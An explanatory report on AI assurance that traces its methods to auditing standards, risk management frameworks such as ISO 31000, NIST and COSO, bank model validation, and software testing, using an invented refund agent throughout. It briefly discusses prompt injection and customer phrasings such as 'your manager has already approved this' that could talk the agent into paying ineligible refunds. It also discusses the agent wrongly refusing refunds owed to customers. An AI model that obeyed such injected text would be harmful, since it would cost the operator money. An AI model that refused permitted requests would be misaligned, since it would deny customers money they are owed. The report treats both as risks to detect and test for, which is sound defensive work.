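# What AI assurance takes from software testing, risk management, auditing, governance and machine learning evaluation

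## What AI assurance is and why it borrows from older fields

AI assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that an AI system, and the organisation behind it, does what someone claims it does. These people may be buyers, regulators, insurers, investors or a company's own board. They usually cannot check the claim themselves, because they lack the technical knowledge or cannot see inside the system, so an assessor checks it for them and reports the findings. Most of the methods come from the older fields of software testing, risk management, auditing, corporate governance and machine learning evaluation.

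People can trust a bad system, or distrust a good one and lose the use of it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body since renamed, based its account of AI assurance on this difference between trust and trustworthiness. In CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), assurance has to solve an information problem (finding out whether the system deserves trust) and a communication problem (getting the evidence to people in a form they can use).

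### An example: the refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop has built an agent on a large language model, an AI model that reads and writes text. The agent reads a customer's refund request, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy and pays or refuses. The shop expects 20,000 requests a month, 2,000 of them ineligible under the policy. The agent may pay up to $200 per request. The team that built it claims that it pays fewer than 1% of ineligible requests.

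The claim allows wrong payments on fewer than 1% of the 2,000 ineligible requests, or at most 19 a month, worth no more than $3,800. An agent that paid everybody would be 90% accurate, because it would decide 18,000 of the 20,000 requests correctly, but it would lose the shop up to $400,000 a month. This is why the claim's error rate is based on ineligible requests only. However, an agent that refused everybody would satisfy the claim, and 18,000 customers would not get the money the shop owed them.

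### The parts of an assurance engagement

The clearest account of what assurance consists of comes from accounting. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance work other than audits or reviews of past financial figures. The assessor gathers enough good evidence to state a conclusion, which should raise the confidence of someone other than the party responsible for what is being examined. The standard sets out five elements, which CDEI carried over to AI almost unchanged: a three-party relationship, a subject, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

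The first of the three parties is the responsible party, who answers for the subject. For the refund agent, that is the team that built it and will run it. The second party, the assessor, examines the agent; accountants call this party the practitioner. The third is the user of the report, in this case the shop's board, which has to decide whether the agent goes live. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), allows the responsible party and the user to belong to the same organisation, as they do here. Managers answer for an operation, the board answers for the whole organisation, and the board can want an independent view of what its managers tell it. The responsible party can't be the report's only user, though. A team that tests its own agent only for its own information may learn a great deal, but its tests don't count as assurance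 in the accounting sense.

An assessor must be able to identify the subject and measure it consistently. IAASB gives examples as varied as greenhouse gas emissions, hiring procedures and "the fitness for purpose of a software package". For the refund agent, the difficulty is deciding what to include in the subject. It could be the language model alone, or the model together with its written instructions, the policy text, the order database and the tool that sends money. The board cares about the whole system because that is what will pay the customers.

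Either the team or the assessor can measure the agent's error rate. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the team tests the agent, reports an error rate of, say, 0.6%, and asks the assessor to check that figure. In a direct engagement, the assessor measures the error rate and reports it.

Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the subject, here the shop's refund policy and the 1% limit. IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. It excludes vague expectations, so "the agent handles refunds responsibly" would not qualify. The choice of criteria can change the result. In IAASB's example of customer satisfaction, one firm might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another might count repeat purchases within three months, and the same shop could look good on one measure and poor on the other. The agent that refuses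 everybody shows that the 1% limit is incomplete, because it leaves out eligible requests wrongly refused, which would change the board's decision. Adding a second limit on those refusals would fix this.

Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Ten thousand test requests are not much use if they all concern unworn shoes. The assessor then states a conclusion in a written report, with either reasonable or limited assurance, the two standard levels.

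None of this is specific to finance. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that ISAE 3000 still applies to subjects other than historical financial information and sustainability reporting, so it can cover an AI system.

### From accounting to AI

CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance*, a blog post from April 2021, gives the usual history. Assurance began as a service that accountants sold, and cyber security and quality management then adapted it. Those fields now have technical standards, repeatable audits, certification schemes and training courses. The post compares buying an AI tool to buying a supermarket ready meal. Neither the shop nor the shopper tests the food, because both rely on earlier checks on farms and in factories. An employer who buys a ready-made AI recruitment tool also needs to rely on earlier checks, but in 2021 most of them did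 not exist.

CDEI looked to finance, health and safety, and construction for models that might transfer to AI. The techniques it lists come from different fields. Impact assessment comes from public policy, and the bias audit comes from discrimination studies, in which researchers send out equally qualified CVs under a white British name and a South Asian name and compare the replies.

CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) sorted the techniques into two families. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard and, according to CDEI, needs independent third parties. Risk assurance starts from an open question about how a system works and what harm it might do. Outsiders can help with this work, but it depends mostly on judgement and does not require independence. The board of the refund shop needs compliance assurance to check whether the agent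 follows the refund policy. Because no standard lists in advance whether or how customers will learn to persuade the agent to depart from that policy, the board also needs risk assurance.

By 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had taken over the work. Its *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation, and lists audits among several techniques for doing so. It also states that assurance requires standards, and that without them "we have advice".

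By that test, much of the current market sells advice. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK market, with a gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024. It also reported that technical standards for AI were still developing, that service quality was unclear, and that none of the existing certifications in AI assurance skills came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. DSIT's response was to build a profession, perhaps with auditing as the first specialism to certify, and in 2026 it set up a consortium to do this. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the founding members include the national bodies for accreditation, standards and measurement and the institute for quality management, which shows that DSIT expects the methods to come from those fields. Work on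 a code of ethics and a skills framework had begun by September 2026, but *One year on* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework and of any professional body among the sector's problems.

AI assurance is a young field with good reason to borrow from older ones. Accountants, software testers and safety engineers have spent decades learning how their own checks fail, and AI assessors who adopt their routines benefit from some of that experience.

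### The dispute over "audit" and "assurance"

The borrowed terms have also caused confusion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) separates audits from assurance in three ways. According to the paper, an audit examines a system's outcomes, while assurance also examines how people designed, built and deployed it. Audits mostly happen after deployment, while assurance continues throughout the system's life. The paper also describes audits as punitive because they establish what is wrong and which rules a system breaks, whereas an assurance assessor works with the people involved to improve the system. Kim and colleagues still count audits as a major element of assurance, but they chose the wider term for their framework, which they tried on two real systems, because "audit" suggests something retrospective and compulsory.

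They base part of this on accounting, where, they write, an audit verifies a firm's statements and records and assurance examines the processes that produced them. The accounting standards do not support that reading. IAASB gives a single definition of an assurance engagement and treats audits and reviews of financial statements as kinds of it, and its current guidance still uses its preferred phrase, "audit and other assurance engagements". The assessor may examine a process or a result, depending on the subject, and one standard example of a subject is the effectiveness of a company's internal controls. On improvement, accounting comes close to the opposite view. IAASB classes work that centres on developing recommendations and helping to carry them out as consulting. An assessor who has helped to repair a system can no longer judge it neutrally. IAASB also warns against inappropriate use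 of the words "assurance" and "audit" in reports on work that falls outside its definition.

Kim and colleagues' distinction does answer a real complaint, though. They cite Birhane and colleagues, who found that audits of AI rarely lead to accountability, partly because auditors focus on models' outputs and overlook the organisation around them. Anyone who has seen only that kind of audit would want a different word for a broader assessment.

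Other writers have broadened "audit" to cover this wider range of work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word for third-party verification of frontier AI companies' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against standards. Their audits would cover internal use of models, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, and would continue through development and deployment. This includes nearly everything that Kim and colleagues, who published within months of them, call assurance.

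In 2021, CDEI found that people were using "audit" for both compliance checks and the CV-style bias test. The terminology is no easier in other languages. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal on Chinese technical vocabulary, offers only a provisional translation of "AI assurance" because the national standard for AI terms appears to have no widely accepted one.

From here on, this report follows accounting usage. Assurance is any activity that gives someone justified confidence in a stated claim about a system or organisation. An audit is a form of assurance in which an assessor systematically examines evidence against criteria and reports a conclusion. It may concern a process or an outcome, and it may come before or after release. Evaluation means measuring what a model or AI system does on a set of tasks or inputs, which is narrower than the meaning Brundage and colleagues give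 it. A third party is an assessor who neither built the system nor is buying or using it. Kim and colleagues require only that the assessor come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify under their definition.

### What makes AI hard to assure, and what each field supplies

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, but the refund agent learned most of its behaviour from data, so an assessor cannot find out when it will pay by reading its code. Its specification is also incomplete, since a refund policy of a few pages does not cover a case such as a coat that a customer wore once to a funeral. The agent may answer the same request differently on a second attempt or when the wording changes. The system also keeps changing as its models and instructions are updated and its users form new habits. Brundage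 and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because of such changes.

Practitioners tend to handle these difficulties with methods their own industry already uses. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), assurance in safety-critical work relied on formal frameworks, such as a standard under development for AI in cars. In business software, it was less formal and grew out of everyday processes. One interviewee used feedback loops and datasets with known correct answers. Another, in financial analytics, treated the AI "as a junior developer" and had several models check one another's work.

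Resaro, an AI assurance vendor, names five fields that the discipline draws on. The fields differ in the questions they are used to answer and in the size of what they normally examine.

| Field | Question it answers | Output | Usual unit of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Which failures matter enough to check, and how much risk is acceptable? | A ranked list of risks, with a control and an owner for each | System in its setting, or organisation |
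| Software testing | Which inputs make the system fail? | Failing cases, and a record of what the tests covered | Component or system |
| Machine learning evaluation | How well does the model perform across a set of tasks? | Scores, with their uncertainty | Model, sometimes system |
| Auditing | Does the evidence support the claim, judged against the criteria? | A written conclusion | Organisation, including its processes and records |
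| Governance | Who is responsible, and who can stop a release? | Policies, roles and recorded decisions | Organisation |

Safety engineering contributes the assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim to sub-claims and evidence. The assurance case fills a gap that *Not All Anquan Is the Same* identifies between two bodies of writing. Risk management and governance frameworks specify what an organisation should manage, while the assurance literature is about turning those requirements into claims that an outsider can review and challenge.

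The last column of the table matters because readers can easily mistake a sound result about one unit for a result about a larger one, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the language model inside the refund agent might answer every question about the refund policy correctly in an evaluation. But if the payment tool accepts the same order number twice, the shop still pays an ineligible request, and testing the model alone won't detect the fault.

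## Risk management: deciding what needs to be assured

The team behind the refund agent has made only one claim about it, and the agent could fail in ways that the claim does not cover. No assessor has time to look for every possible failure, so someone has to decide which ones to gather evidence about. Assurance takes its method for deciding from risk management. The method starts from an organisation's objectives and what people know about the system, and it produces a ranked list of risks, called a risk register. An assessor can turn the most serious entries into claims to check.

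### The ISO 31000 cycle

The usual reference for the method is *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is 16 pages of guidance for any kind of organisation. Because it is only guidance, ISO does not allow its use for certification. A committee is working on a draft of the third edition.

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good surprises as well as bad ones. The definition ties every risk to somebody's objectives. For example, refusing a refund to a customer who is owed one is a risk to the shop only if treating customers fairly is one of its objectives.

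The organisation begins the cycle by setting out the context, which covers the decision it faces, what the system includes, which objectives matter and how much risk it is willing to take. In the refund example, the decision is whether to go live, and the system is the whole agent, including the payment tool. Suppose the board will tolerate an expected loss of $5,000 a month from wrong payments, but no loss above $50,000 in any one month. ISO wants the organisation to set such criteria at the start, although it can amend them later. A board that sees the estimates first may be tempted to set its limits just above them.

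The next step is to identify the risks. Comcover's *Undertaking the Risk Management Process* (2020), a guide from the Australian government's insurance fund, recommends workshops with people who know the work. It also warns that the most damaging risks are often the ones an organisation believes it manages well. The UK Government's *The Orange Book*, a guide for public bodies, separates causes, events and consequences, and advises against listing a risk that only restates an objective in the negative. "The agent fails to handle refunds correctly" would be such an entry, and nobody could test it. An assessor could look for evidence on each part of a better entry: a customer finds wording that makes the agent ignore the 30-day limit and posts it online (cause), the agent pays everyone who copies it (event), and the shop loses a large sum in a few days (consequence).

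### Two ways of finding hazards

Workshop participants identify only the risks they happen to think of. Safety engineers have more systematic methods, and AI assessors have borrowed two of them.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from US military engineering in the 1940s. The analyst lists the parts of a system or the steps of a process, asks how each could fail, and records the effect, the cause and any existing control. In the classic version, the analyst scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores. The refund agent, for example, could fail at the step "send the payment" by paying twice for one order. If the team scores this 4 for severity, 5 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, the product is 160. A misread purchase date might score 4, 6 and 3, for a product of 72, so the team would look at the payment step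 first.

FMEA takes failures one at a time, which makes it thorough about parts and weak on accidents in which every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson at MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for those accidents. In the handbook she wrote with John Thomas in 2018, the analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back.
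3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The refund agent's main command is "pay". Paying is unsafe if the customer has kept the goods or if the warehouse hasn't yet scanned the parcel. Withholding payment is unsafe if the shop owes the money. If the order database updates only overnight, a customer who was paid in the morning can ask again in the afternoon, when the database still shows no refund, and the agent pays a second time. The model has applied the policy correctly, the database has updated on schedule and the payment tool has carried out its command. An analyst looking for a broken part could easily miss this problem, but STPA leads directly to it because it requires the analyst to ask what feedback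 the agent had when it paid.

Rismani, Shelby, Smart and colleagues tried both methods on AI in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a case study of text-to-image models. They analysed three stages: preparing the data, combining the image model with other models in a product, and use. Both methods found social and ethical failures as well as functional ones, although neither was designed for social or ethical harm. Many of the failures came from interactions between models, between the product and its users, or between development teams, so the analysts could find them with very little information about the image model, which is useful to an assessor who cannot see inside a model. The study does not show that the methods find more hazards than a good workshop would, or that the hazards they find are the ones that later cause harm.

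The other doubt is whether companies can practically use the two methods. *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (Rismani et al., 2023) reports interviews with 30 industry practitioners, who thought the methods could give their risk work a suitable structure but expected real difficulty fitting them into the fast pace of machine learning companies.

### The refund agent's two losses

After listing the risks, the team has to estimate how large each one is. ISO calls this step "analysis" and asks for the likelihood and consequences of each event, the effectiveness of existing controls and how confident the team is in its estimates. An average error rate is a poor guide to the size of a risk, as two entries on the refund agent's list show.

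At the 1% ceiling, the agent wrongly pays 20 of the month's 2,000 ineligible requests. If these payments average $150, routine errors cost $3,000 a month. For the other entry, the shared trick, suppose there is a 2% chance each month that a trick spreads and causes 1,500 wrong payments at the $200 limit.

| | Routine errors | Shared trick |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments when it happens | 20 | 1,500 |
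| Average payment | $150 | $200 |
| Loss when it happens | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance in a given month | Near certain | 2% |
| Expected monthly cost | $3,000 | $6,000 |

The trick has twice the expected cost of routine errors, but a test on ordinary requests would not include it, and the shop's own records would not show it in 49 months out of 50. An error rate of 0.6% measured from either source could be accurate for routine requests and still leave out two-thirds of the expected loss at the ceiling. The chance of twelve months in a row without the trick is 0.98¹², so the chance of at least one month with it in a year is about 21%.

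ISO uses "evaluation" to mean comparing estimates like these with the criteria. Losses from routine errors fit within the $5,000 the board allows, but losses from the trick do not. A $300,000 month, however unlikely, would be six times the limit for a single month.

The team then chooses a treatment. ISO's options include dropping the activity, removing the source of the risk, changing its likelihood or consequences, sharing it through insurance or a contract, and knowingly keeping it. Halving the rate of routine errors would save $1,500 a month. A circuit breaker that halts all payments after 150 suspicious ones would cut the loss in the worst month from $300,000 to $30,000. That would lower the trick's expected cost from $6,000 to $600 a month, saving $5,400. If the team adds only the circuit breaker, the residual risk (what remains after controls) is $3,600 a month, which the board can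 accept.

The calculation also gives the assessor something new to check, because the shop now depends on the breaker stopping payments by the 150th. Comcover asks both whether a control's design would deal with the risk and whether people and systems operate it as designed. A breaker that alerts an inbox nobody reads at weekends would fail the second test. Comcover also advises stronger controls for risks that arrive without warning, which may include a trick posted online on a Friday evening. The breaker also creates a risk, since a rush of honest returns after Christmas could trip it and leave thousands of customers waiting.

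The last step in the cycle is monitoring. The shop needs to revisit its 2% when the model changes, when the policy changes, or when someone publishes a trick that works on another shop's agent. Comcover suggests that identifying risks once a year is enough where they hardly change from year to year, but that condition doesn't hold for an AI agent whose supplier updates the model every few months.

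### From one project to the whole organisation

A register for one agent doesn't address whether the shop should have such an agent at all. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) covers this broader question. COSO is a committee sponsored by five US professional bodies in accounting, finance and internal audit. Its framework has 20 principles in five components, which range from governance and culture to reporting.

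COSO's main addition is to consider risk while an organisation is choosing its strategy. Managers usually ask what could upset a strategy they have already chosen, but according to COSO, more value is lost when the strategy doesn't fit the organisation's mission or when nobody has thought through its implications. The shop's board would therefore compare the agent with alternatives before asking about its error rate. One alternative, an agent that recommends a decision and leaves the payment to a clerk, would be slower and need more staff, but it would be much harder for a trick to spread through it.

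COSO also asks for a portfolio view, in which the organisation adds up the risk it has taken on. Suppose the same language model handles refunds, answers customers' questions and sets discounts. The three managers responsible might each accept a small risk of a faulty update, but the board faces the risk that one faulty update will hit all three services on the same day.

In *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), COSO applies its older framework for internal control to generative AI. It sorts uses of the technology into eight types of capability, including ingestion, transformation, posting and orchestration, and names risks such as model drift and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. The refund agent reads customers' messages and sends out money, so it needs controls on both the messages and the payments.

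The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the cycle to AI in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which has four functions.

| NIST function | Closest part of ISO 31000 | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Leadership, roles and risk criteria | The board sets its loss limits and names an owner for the agent |
| Map | Context and identification | The team lists who is affected and how the agent could fail |
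| Measure | Analysis, and some monitoring | Testers estimate error rates and record what they could not measure |
| Manage | Evaluation, treatment and monitoring | The team installs the breaker and plans for incidents |

NIST's Govern function runs through the other three. Mapping should give the organisation enough information for an initial decision on whether to go ahead. NIST makes measurement a separate function, whereas ISO treats it as one possible technique of analysis. NIST's approach suits AI because nobody can work out a model's error rate from its design. NIST also asks organisations to document the risks they cannot or will not measure, which gives an assessor a list of gaps to start from. However, it leaves the level of acceptable risk to the organisation, so two shops could follow the framework faithfully and release agents that cause very different losses.

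### How banks challenge a model

Banks were managing the risks of models before most AI developers existed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the statistical models that banks use to price loans, estimate losses and detect fraud. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are objective, understand the model and can get it changed. According to SR 11-7, this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A review is therefore weaker if the reviewer's bonus depends on the model's launch or if managers can ignore the reviewer.

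Kim and colleagues still list SR 11-7 among the main guidance for managing AI risk inside organisations, but it no longer applies. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April 2026, replaced it. The new text keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation:

- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data.
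- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare its outputs with what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** they check whether it still works as products, customers and markets change.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A shop that pays to use an AI company's language model is in a similar position.

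In other respects the new guidance is looser. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the frequency now depends on the model. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. Most importantly for AI assurance, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must rely on their general risk management for those systems. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

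Despite the exclusion, effective challenge may still work for language models. The refund shop could appoint a reviewer from outside the team who understands such models and has enough standing to delay the launch. The details of validation transfer less well. A reviewer of a loan default model can dispute the theory behind it, for instance that people with heavy debts are more likely to miss payments, but has no comparable theory to dispute about why a language model pays a refund. The Federal Reserve allows reviewers of hard-to-explain models to compare them with other models instead, and the shop could do this too. Outcomes analysis works for the refunds that the agent pays, because warehouse staff will open the parcels and see whether the goods were worn. It works badly for refusals, because a customer whom the agent wrongly turned away may give up, and the shop will never learn of the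 mistake.

### What risk matrices get wrong

Many organisations skip numerical estimates and place each risk on a matrix, with likelihood on one side and consequence on the other. In Comcover's version, likelihood runs from "rare" to "almost certain" and consequence from "insignificant" to "catastrophic". A risk's position on the matrix determines its rating, from low to extreme.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Tony Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because so many different risks share a cell or a colour. Matrices can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. In one of his examples, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and split into "low" and "high" at 0.5, and each hazard's likelihood equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is rated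 medium because one of its scores is high, but its expected loss is 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is rated low, but its expected loss is 0.141. In this example, every hazard rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every hazard rated low, so a manager who followed the ratings would do worse than one who tossed a coin.

Cox's example depends on likelihood falling as severity rises. This pattern is common, and the refund agent fits it. Suppose the shop numbers Comcover's categories from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Routine errors are almost certain (5) and minor (2), so they score 10. The shared trick is rare (1) and major (4), so it scores 4. The team would work on the routine errors first, although the trick costs twice as much on average. The scores also depend on the period over which likelihood is judged. A 2% chance each month is a 21% chance each year, so someone thinking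 in years might call the trick "unlikely" (2) and double its score to 8. FMEA's multiplied scores have the same weakness, and in 2019 the US and German car industry bodies replaced them with a table of priorities in their joint handbook.

A risk matrix can help with a first sorting of a long list, since a group with no data can still agree that one risk looks worse than another. Defenders can also argue that a matrix is meant to start a discussion. Comcover insists that each organisation calibrate its own grid, and Cox set out conditions that a matrix must meet to avoid the worst reversals in ranking. But these points don't justify using the colours to decide where an assurance budget goes when someone could have written down an estimate such as "2% a month, $300,000". ISO 31000 does not require a matrix.

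### Harms with no track record

Another problem is that nobody knows whether the 2% is right. Insurers can count past house fires, but a new kind of agent has no such history. From its own experience, after a year without a mass trick, the shop could be 95% confident only that the monthly chance was no higher than about 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take almost 25 years without an incident, on an agent that stayed the same throughout.

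ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, especially when they are severe, and suggests combining techniques. The shop can start by asking how wrong its estimate would have to be to change the decision. At a monthly chance of 1%, the trick's expected cost is $3,000, the same as that of routine errors. At 0.2% it is $600, and at 10% it is $30,000, so the ranking of the two risks is uncertain. The case for the breaker is stronger, because even if the chance is only 0.2%, a single $300,000 month would exceed the board's limit.

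Dividing the estimate into steps also helps. Suppose there is a 20% monthly chance that someone finds a working trick, a 25% chance that it then spreads widely, and a 40% chance that the shop fails to notice before 1,500 payments have gone out. Multiplying these gives the 2%. The three numbers are still judgements, but people can argue about each one separately and investigate the first by paying skilled testers to attack the agent.

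*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine much larger models of this kind for cyberattacks assisted by frontier AI. Each model splits an attack into stages and estimates how AI assistance would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, linked those quantities to AI systems' scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Simulations then combined the estimates and carried their uncertainty through to the result. The results indicated that AI would make attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets.

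This does not supply the missing base rates. The link from a benchmark score to real damage rests on opinion, and a simulation can make shared guesses look precise. But unlike with a matrix, a critic can find a doubtful number, replace it and see how the result changes.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

So far, the calculation has counted only the shop's money. Suppose the agent also refuses 2% of the 18,000 eligible requests. Each month, 360 customers would lose $150 each, for a total of $54,000, six times the combined expected cost of routine errors and the trick. The shop's accounts would show that loss as a saving, so a risk register based on the shop's financial objectives would omit it or even list it as an opportunity. The bank guidance has a similar bias, since the Federal Reserve defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences.

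A private firm that follows ISO or NIST sets its own limit on acceptable risk, although both frameworks consider more than harm to the firm. ISO says decisions should take account of consequences for people outside the organisation, and risk treatment should reflect legal obligations and stakeholders' views as well as economics. NIST's framework covers harm to people and the environment as well as to the organisation. The firm may consult its customers, but that does not oblige it to accept their limits. For risks to the public, the UK Government commits itself to involving those concerned and to reducing risk to a tolerable level where action is cost-effective.

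The gap is wider for frontier AI, where a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack may harm its developer far less than it harms the victims. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed explicit limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They preferred this in principle to a capability threshold, which limits what the model can do, but judged risk estimates too unreliable for companies to base release decisions directly on them. They therefore advised companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the level of acceptable risk.

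Campos, Papadatos and colleagues described how to put such limits into practice in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). A developer first states how much risk is tolerable, then translates that limit into pairs of measurable conditions. If a risk indicator, such as a benchmark score, passes a certain point, a control indicator has to reach a matching level. For the refund agent, the rule might be that if testers' tricks succeed more than once in a hundred attempts, the breaker must stop payments after 50 instead of 150.

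Part of this has entered European regulation. Companies that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to define measurable tiers of systemic risk, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for error. These are risks to the public, so a signatory cannot consider only its own losses. But the signatory proposes the tiers itself, and an outsider has to judge whether they are strict enough. For refund agents, a consumer regulator could go further and set the limit on wrongful refusals itself, regardless of how much risk the shop would accept.

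## Software testing: finding faults when the right answer is not specified

A risk register lists what could go wrong with the refund agent. To find out whether it does go wrong, a tester runs the agent on chosen inputs and compares the results with a description of what it should do. This produces failing cases for the developers to fix and a record of what the tests covered. Nearly all real systems have too many possible inputs to try them all, as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 1* (2022) notes, so testers use a sample. Most testing techniques are ways of choosing that sample well. With AI systems, testers also need ways to judge a result when nobody has written down the right answer.

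### Verification, validation and levels of testing

Verification checks whether a system matches its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of the people who will use it. If the refund policy gives customers 30 days to request a refund, a verification test sends a request on day 31 and checks that the agent refuses it. The agent could pass every such test and still fail validation, for example because customers whose parcels arrived broken can't work out how to send the photograph it asks for.

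In software engineering, validation is an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. Machine learning developers instead "validate" a model by measuring it repeatedly during training so that they can adjust the training, as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. A supplier who reports that a model has passed validation may therefore mean only that its own developers used some of their data to tune it.

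Testers work at several levels. A unit test checks a single component, such as the function that counts the days since a purchase. An integration test checks whether components work together. It would reveal that the overnight database update let a customer collect two refunds in one day, if the tester thought to send both requests before midnight. A system test runs the complete agent, from the customer's message to the payment, usually on a copy of the order database and without real money.

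Regression testing means rerunning old tests after any change to see whether something that used to work has broken. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish it from retesting, which checks that a repair has worked, and they include changes to the system's surroundings as well as to the system. With ordinary software, a tester can often rerun only the tests that concern code near the change. The shop can't narrow the tests this way for an agent that uses a language model. A new sentence about gift cards in the agent's instructions may alter how it treats worn shoes, and an update from the model's supplier may alter anything, so the shop has to rerun the whole set.

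Because the agent's answers vary, the shop also has to run each test more than once. Suppose an update makes the agent pay a particular ineligible request 10% of the time. A single run would miss this fault nine times out of ten. The tester would need 29 runs of that request for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is correct. Mol and Collewijn (2021), in *Quality and Testing of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from a Dutch association of testers, explain the idea with a program that predicts house prices in euros. In the ordinary version, experts write a formula: 700 times the living space, plus 500 times the plot area, plus 8,000 for each bedroom, plus a score for the postcode. For a house with a living space of 110, a plot of 173 and four bedrooms, the correct answer is €195,500 plus the postcode score,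 and any other answer is a fault. If the tester doubts the formula, the experts can check it.

In the machine learning version, a program learns its weights from examples of houses and their prices. Suppose it predicts €390,000 for a house that sold for €400,000. This may be a fault, or a good estimate of a price that no formula could predict exactly. Nobody chose the weights, so there is no expert to ask whether they are right. A tester can still measure the average error over many houses, but can't mark a single prediction as passed or failed. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020), which gives guidelines on testing AI, identifies the oracle problem as the main challenge.

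The refund policy gives the refund agent a partial oracle, but it has two weaknesses. The first is the time it takes to use, because a person has to read each test request and decide what the policy requires. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article on software built with language models, says that real confidence often requires millions of inputs, because failures can be rare and small changes in phrasing matter so much. A clerk who judged 30 requests an hour would need more than 33,000 hours for the first million. A shop that rents a ready-made model also usually lacks the labelled examples that developers who trained their own models could keep back for testing.

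The other weakness is that the policy doesn't cover every case. Two experienced clerks could disagree about the coat a customer wore once to a funeral, and collecting more labels would only record their disagreement. The shop has to decide what it wants before anyone can test whether the agent does it.

### Metamorphic testing on the refund agent

Metamorphic testing avoids much of the work of labelling by checking a relation between two outputs instead of checking each one. In the standard example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.3 but does know that sin(π − x) equals sin(x) for every x. If a program's results for 1.3 and π − 1.3 differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

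*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of metamorphic testing, credits the method to Chen. The tester changes each source input in a chosen way to make a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and checks whether the inputs and outputs together satisfy an expected relation. For the refund agent, the most useful relation is that rewording an ineligible request should not make it eligible. If x is an ineligible request, x′ is a rewording of it and f is the agent's decision, then f(x) and f(x′) should both be "refuse".

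Suppose a customer writes that she bought some shoes 45 days ago, has worn them and wants her money back. The agent refuses. The tester then sends a politer version, a version full of spelling mistakes and a version that mentions the 45 days only in the last line. If the agent pays any of them, the tester has found a fault without having to judge that version separately. Other relations test other risks:

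| Change to the request | What should happen | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Move the purchase date further back | A refusal stays a refusal | The agent misreads dates |
| Add "your manager has already approved this" | A refusal stays a refusal | Customers can talk the agent round |
| Change only the customer's name | The decision stays the same | The agent discriminates |
| Split one refund into two requests | The total paid does not rise | Customers can get round the $200 limit |

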